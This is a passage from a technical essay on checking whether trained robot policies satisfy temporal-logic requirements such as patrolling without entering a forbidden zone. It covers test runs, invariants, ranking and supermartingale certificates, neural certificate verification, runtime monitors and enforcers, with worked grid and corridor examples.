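A weaker guarantee is that the answer will eventually be right and stay right. In the two rooms, a tester can announce "G ¬yellow has satisfaction probability 1" until the robot first enters yellow, and "it has satisfaction probability 0" from then on. With probability one, this tester makes only finitely many wrong announcements in either room. But until the robot enters yellow, no one can tell whether the current announcement is wrong.

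Recent work offers guarantees of this kind for training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) argues that parameters such as the minimum transition probability and the mixing time are typically unknown, which limits the use of PAC guarantees. Its algorithm refines its estimates of these parameters in stages and converges to an optimal policy for reaching a goal. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) achieves the same with a single table of values and no model of the environment. It assumes that the environment has no end components (sets of states in which an agent can choose to stay for ever), which rules out any room where the robot can stand still on bare floor.

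It is sensible to require that a training method converge, since one that doesn't may stay wrong however long it runs. But knowing that the method converges is of little use to someone who has to judge a trained agent today.

### Neural policies in continuous simulators

Daca and colleagues consider a known minimum probability a light assumption in many realistic settings. For example, bounds on chemical reaction rates are usually known, and an engineer can often read the smallest probability from a model's source code. The assumption is usually false or useless for a neural network that drives a robot through a continuous space.

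If the policy adds continuous random noise to its actions, each exact successor state has probability zero, so no positive minimum exists. Exact states also never recur, so there are no repeated visits to count. Rounding makes the system finite, but if a simulator draws one 32-bit random number per step, the minimum probability can still be as low as 2⁻³². At that value, 99 per cent confidence would take about 20 billion visits to every state. A recurrence time is no easier to obtain, because its definition also requires exact returns.

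Dividing the room into cells and treating each cell as one state does not by itself solve the problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) suggests a finite abstraction of this kind for extending its guarantees to continuous environments, but describes that extension, along with dropping all assumptions about the environment, as a challenge for future work. The robot whose path drifts outwards can pass through the same large cells on every lap until it starts to miss blue. Its chance of leaving the pattern depends on exactly where it is within a cell, so repeated visits to the cell are not repeated trials of the same event. A sound abstraction would need bounds on the transition probabilities that hold for every point in the cell, and runs alone can't supply those.

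The assumption is easier to justify in a grid world with deterministic moves and a policy that picks one of a few actions at random. A designer can make it true by setting every action probability below 0.01 to zero and scaling up the rest. If the policy has no memory apart from the automaton state, the closed loop is finite and its minimum transition probability is at least 0.01. About 500 visits to each state in a candidate set are then real evidence that the run has settled there, although only for the modified policy. A tester could repeat this in several hundred random layouts, get one verdict on the unbounded formula from each, and use binomial statistics to estimate the satisfaction probability.

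## What kind of evidence covers the steps nobody observed?

Test runs support a claim about an endless run only together with assumptions about rare events or settling times. A proof instead checks one step from every state that a run could be in, then uses induction to cover all later steps. The proof relies on a certificate, usually a set of states or a function that gives each state a number. Constructing one requires a model of the agent and its environment.

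### Proving that the robot never enters yellow

An inductive invariant is a set I of closed-loop states that meets three conditions:

- every possible starting state is in I;
- every step from a state in I leads to a state in I;
- no state in I has the robot in yellow.

The run starts in I, and if it is in I at step t, it is in I at step t + 1. It is therefore in I at every step, and G ¬yellow holds.

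In the deterministic patrol on six cells, the recorded loop did not include starts in the top right or bottom right cells, but an invariant of seven states covers all five cells outside yellow.

| Cell | Automaton state | State after the next move | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottom right | blue due | top right, blue due | 5 |
| top right | blue due | top middle, blue due | 4 |
| bottom left | blue due | top left, green due | 3 |
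| top middle | blue due | top left, green due | 3 |
| top left | green due | top middle, green due | 2 |
| top middle | green due | top right, round complete | 1 |
| top right | round complete | top middle, blue due | 0 |

Every state in the third column also appears as a row, and no row is in yellow. If the policy instead moved left from the bottom right cell into yellow, the check would fail at the first row. A recording that starts in the bottom left cell would never include that move, however long it was.

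When positions are continuous, the states can't be listed, so a function B defines the set. B is a barrier function, or barrier certificate, if there is a threshold c such that B is at most c at every start, B is above c everywhere in yellow, and whenever B is at most c, it is still at most c after the next step. The states with B ≤ c then form an inductive invariant. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses separate thresholds for the starts and the unsafe states, which leaves a margin.

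Suppose a robot drives along a corridor where the yellow areas on both sides begin 1 unit from the centre line. The robot starts within 0.3 of the centre. At each step its steering removes 20 per cent of its offset y, and the uneven floor pushes it sideways by w, which is at most 0.1 in either direction, so the next offset is 0.8y + w. Take B = |y| and c = 0.5. If |y| ≤ 0.5, the next offset is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 in either direction. This holds for every position within 0.5 of the centre and every possible push, so the robot stays within 0.5 at all future steps and never reaches yellow.

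As Alavi and colleagues recount, a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate. Finding and checking one is hard.

### Proving that it keeps coming back

An invariant can't prove recurrence, because a robot that stands still also stays in I. Recurrence requires a ranking function V, which gives each state in I a non-negative whole number such that

- at every state in I that is not accepting, the next step lowers V by at least 1;
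- at accepting states, V may change to any other value.

From a state with V = n, the robot must make an accepting visit within n steps, because V would otherwise fall below zero. The step after that visit leads to another state in I, where the same argument applies. The robot therefore makes infinitely many accepting visits.

The last column of the table is such a function. It falls by 1 in each of the first six rows and jumps from 0 to 3 after the accepting visit in the last row. Since no state in the table is in yellow, those seven rows prove GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬yellow from all five starting cells.

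They also prove a deadline, because the robot completes its first round within 5 steps and each later round exactly 4 steps after the previous one. In an infinite system, V may jump higher after each visit, so even a robot whose rounds keep getting longer can have a ranking function.

### Random systems

If moves can fail, V needn't fall at every step, but it has to fall on average. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first certificate of this kind for every property that LTL can express. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one. For recurrence, their conditions require a non-negative function V, an invariant I that the run never leaves, and constants ε > 0 and M > 0 such that

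E[V(next state) | s] ≤ V(s) − ε if s is in I and not accepting,

E[V(next state) | s] ≤ V(s) + M if s is in I and accepting.

With probability one, the run then visits accepting states infinitely often, because the expected wait for the next visit from a state s is at most V(s)/ε. V starts at V(s), falls by ε on average at each step before that visit, and can't go below zero.

The table still works when each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot in place. In the first six rows, V falls by 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays the same, so its expected value falls by 0.9. After an accepting visit, the robot either reaches the top middle cell, where V is 3, or stays on green with blue due, where V is 4. The expected value is 3.1, so M = 3.1 is large enough. From the bottom left cell, the expected wait for the first completed round is at most 3/0.9, or about 3.3 steps.

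If the robot can occasionally slip from the top middle cell into yellow, the check fails because one possible successor state is outside I. A recording of 100 laps usually doesn't include that slip.

For persistence, written FG green, V must fall by ε on average at every step outside green and never rise on average inside it, so only finitely many steps can be outside green. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy give a similar example in which a number x starts at 100 and at each step is halved and then changed by random noise of at most 0.1. The requirement is that x settles between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1. Until x enters that interval, they use V = x + 1. For x ≥ 1, the expected next value of V is at most 0.5x + 1, which is at least 0.5 lower than the current value. The supporting invariant shows that x never falls below −0.2 and that it stays between −0.2 and 0.9 after settling.

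### Certificates from value functions

Reinforcement learning already computes functions that resemble V. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted reward from each state. If the reward is 1 at accepting states and 0 elsewhere, the value rises on average as the robot nears its next visit to an accepting state, because that reward is discounted over fewer steps. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), therefore gives a function that falls on average.

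*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proved that this difference is a valid certificate for recurrence if the policy satisfies the property with probability one and the expected wait for the next visit is bounded. A second reward scheme covers LTL in general.

They tested the theory on a 20 × 20 grid with a slippery floor, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. One of the eight specifications, like the patrol, requires reaching a and b again and again and never entering a hole. For each specification they computed the value functions exactly for one good and one bad policy and checked the conditions at every state of the invariant. Every good policy passed and every bad one failed, which matched the results from PRISM, a model checker for random systems. PRISM put the bad patrol policy's satisfaction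 probability at 0.83, so four runs of that policy drawn at random would all succeed nearly half the time.

A grid this small doesn't need certificates, because a model checker can settle the question directly. Certificates are useful in infinite state spaces, where the value function would be a neural network with errors. Abate, Contro and colleagues leave that case to future work. A poorly trained value function that passes the final check is still as good a proof as an exact one, because the check doesn't depend on where the function came from.

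### Checked at samples or checked everywhere

Many recent certificates are neural networks. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual two-phase procedure, in which training makes the network satisfy the conditions at sampled states and formal verification then has to establish them for the whole state space. Only the second phase produces a proof. A network that meets the conditions at a million sampled states is a promising candidate, but it may still violate them at a state that wasn't sampled.

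A limit on how fast the functions can change lets us bound their values between sampled points. Suppose the expected change in V is −0.02 at every sampled point along a line, and this quantity can vary by at most 1 per unit of distance. With samples 0.1 apart, some positions are 0.05 from the nearest one, so the expected change there could be as high as +0.03. With samples 0.02 apart, it is at most −0.01 at every position, so the condition holds along the whole line. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of variables. At this spacing, an 8-unit line needs 400, a square room 160,000, and a system with four such variables about 26 billion.

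*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) applies this principle to tasks like ¬yellow U blue in stochastic environments. The policies and certificates are neural networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. A learner trains the certificate on samples, and a verifier divides the state space into cells and checks a stricter condition in each. If a cell fails the check, the verifier divides it further or returns a point from it to the learner as a counterexample. The learner also adjusts the policy, so the verified policy may differ from the one that reinforcement learning produced.

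To prove a success probability of at least ρ, the certificate must be at most 1 at every start, be at least 1/(1 − ρ) in yellow, and fall on average until the robot reaches blue. Because its expected value never rises above 1, it reaches 1/(1 − ρ) with probability at most 1 − ρ. For ρ = 99.9999 per cent the certificate must reach a million, which makes it very steep and the cells very small. Badings and colleagues instead train its logarithm, which has to reach only about 14. With this change and tighter limits on how fast the networks can change, they proved 99.9999 per cent on all four of their two-variable benchmarks, while their reimplementation of the earlier method did not prove that level on any of them.

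Verifiers for neural networks often adapt how they divide the inputs to the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes branch and bound, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a set of inputs. If the limits are too loose to decide the question, the verifier splits the set and tries again on each part. Unless it runs out of time, it ends with a proof for every part or a counterexample.

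Alavi and colleagues avoid most of the cells by considering only monotone systems, where raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. For example, more cars on a road now never means fewer cars later. The unsafe states must also be those where some variable is too high. The barrier function can then be monotone too, so checking two corners of each cell is enough. If any state in the cell has B ≤ c, so does the lowest corner. In that case, the verifier only has to confirm that the highest corner moves to a state with B ≤ c, because every other state in the cell moves to one that is no higher.

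| Work | System | State variables | Property | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | reach the goal safely, 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Badings and colleagues | linear system, hard layout | 2 | reach the goal safely, 99.9999% | 175 s |
| Alavi and colleagues | road traffic | 1,000 | safety | 542 s |
| Alavi and colleagues | oscillators on a power-grid layout | 13,659 | safety | 787 s |
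| Alavi and colleagues | ribosome flow | 1,000 | safety | 14,113 s |

The oscillator network took 13,666 simulator queries. One rival method didn't converge on it within 12 hours, and another ran out of memory. But this result doesn't carry over to a patrolling robot, because a yellow zone in the middle of a room isn't a region where some variable is too high, and moving the robot to the right can change its next turn in either direction. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the unsafe set must still have the required form. They also assume monotonicity from prior knowledge of the system, since queries alone can't establish it.

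*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, notes that verifying a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe either. For example, a network may provably brake whenever yellow is within a metre, but the robot may still slide two metres. The case study describes earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance that solved this problem by proving a set of rules safe for all time and then verifying that the network obeys them.

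None of these neural results covers a patrol. Abate, Contro and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that no method existed for learning supermartingale certificates from data for general LTL properties. So although the theory is ready, the tools are not yet ready to apply it to a neural policy that must satisfy GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬yellow in a continuous random room.

### The proof is about a model

The usual objection is that the theorem applies to a mathematical model, which may not match the robot's real environment. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, illustrate this with a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forward or, with probability 1/4, slips 0.01 back. Its distance to the target therefore falls by 0.005 per step on average, and that distance can itself serve as the certificate. On a slope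 that the model left out, the robot slips more often and the certificate's condition fails.

A mismatch invalidates the proof, but the robot may still satisfy the property. If the slip probability on the slope is 0.35, for example, the distance still falls by 0.003 per step on average, and a certificate with a smaller ε proves that the robot arrives.

The simplest reply is to leave room for error. The corridor proof above assumed pushes of up to 0.1, but some threshold c below 1 works for any limit below 0.2, so the guarantee still holds for pushes nearly twice as strong as assumed. Somebody still has to justify the limit, and if it comes from measurements, the guarantee holds only at the confidence level of that limit.

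*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) certifies a whole range of models at once. The method treats unknown quantities, such as a slip rate, as extra state variables that never change, so one certificate has to work for all their values. A variant divides the range into values for which the specification provably holds, values for which it provably fails, and a small undecided remainder. In the general setting, the controller may depend on the unknown values, so a real robot could use it only if it could measure them. This problem doesn't arise for a fixed trained policy, because there are no actions left to choose. The experiments so far cover random walks, which are far simpler than a robot in a room.

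Giacobbe and colleagues test the certificate during operation. Their monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that the certificate will change by more than the proof allows. For the robot on the slope, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. If the monitor stakes half its wealth each time, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At the assumed slip rate of 1/4, the average factor is exactly 1. If the true rate is 1/2, the wealth typically grows by about 10 per cent a step and passes 20, the alarm threshold, after about 32 steps. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/20, however long the robot runs.

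Ordinary monitors can't test GF blue, but this monitor can test the one-step condition that a proof of GF blue depends on. Small mismatches are still hard to detect. In one test the controller delivered 5 per cent less input than designed, which violated the condition at every step, yet the best of three monitors raised an alarm in only 19 of 50 runs. With 20 per cent less input, all three raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,300 to 2,300 observations. In another test, on water tanks, the violations were rarer and weaker and no monitor raised an alarm in any of 50 runs, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence for the model.

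### Watching the robot in operation

Monitoring the specification itself needs no model of the robot. The monitor reads the labels as they arrive, in the actual room and for as long as the robot works. It reports a visit to yellow when it happens and a violation of a bounded requirement when the deadline passes. For example, suppose blue is a charger that the robot must reach at least once in every 200 steps. If the robot jams after a visit at step 5,000, the monitor raises an alarm at step 5,200.

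The monitor's log grows as the robot runs, and after a million steps it shows whether the robot met every deadline that has fallen due. It can't confirm GF blue, since no finite prefix can, and it covers each step only after the robot has taken it. A certificate covers the next million steps in advance, but only for the model. The two complement each other because the monitor can catch a failure caused by something the model left out.

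### Stepping in

Runtime enforcement changes the agent's behaviour to prevent violations, whereas a monitor only reports them. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes enforcers that suppress a system's actions or insert new ones. A sound enforcer always upholds the property, and a transparent one does not alter behaviour that already satisfies it.

Abate, Feron and Coogan pair an untrusted controller, which could be a trained agent, with a simple backup controller that can keep the robot safe indefinitely once it is in a known region of states. Before each step, an enforcer simulates the agent's planned actions. If the plan leads back to the known region without breaking the specification, the robot takes the first planned action and the enforcer stores the rest. If not, the robot follows the plan stored at the previous step back to the region,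 and the backup controller takes over permanently. This method enforces any LTL safety property indefinitely, provided the simulation is accurate.

The enforcer may also end the patrol. If the backup controller parks the robot on bare floor and keeps control, one bad plan guarantees G ¬yellow but makes GF blue false. An enforcer that hands control back might still leave GF blue false, because the agent may keep proposing the same shortcut through yellow and be stopped each time. The agent and enforcer together form a different closed loop from the agent alone, so visit counts from tests without the enforcer don't apply, and the combination needs its own tests.

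Deadlines are safety properties, so an enforcer could in principle uphold "blue in every 200 steps" too. Its backup controller would then have to reach blue in time from every state in its region, which would make it a patrol controller itself. Abate, Feron and Coogan leave out liveness because enforcing it seems to amount to designing such a controller from scratch.

### What a demonstration adds to a proof

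A proof takes the labelling function, the model and the formula as given. A run of the real robot tests all three.

If the robot's camera labels a faded yellow mat as bare floor, the proof of G ¬yellow remains valid, but anyone watching will see the robot drive across the mat.

The certificate makes a demonstration more useful for testing the model than a plotted path alone, because the tester can compute the function V at every logged state and plot it over time. On the six-cell patrol from the bottom left, the values should be 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 and so on. If the log shows 3, 2, 2, the robot failed to make a move that the deterministic model requires, and that one step refutes the model. Under a random model, a single step without a decrease is normal, so the tester needs a statistical test like the betting monitor.

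No verifier can check whether the formula matches what people wanted, because only they know that. For example, a robot that drives into the blue region and parks there satisfies GF blue ∧ G ¬yellow, and a certificate for it is easy to find. But someone who wanted the robot to patrol between blue and green can see from a few seconds of video that the formula should have mentioned green.
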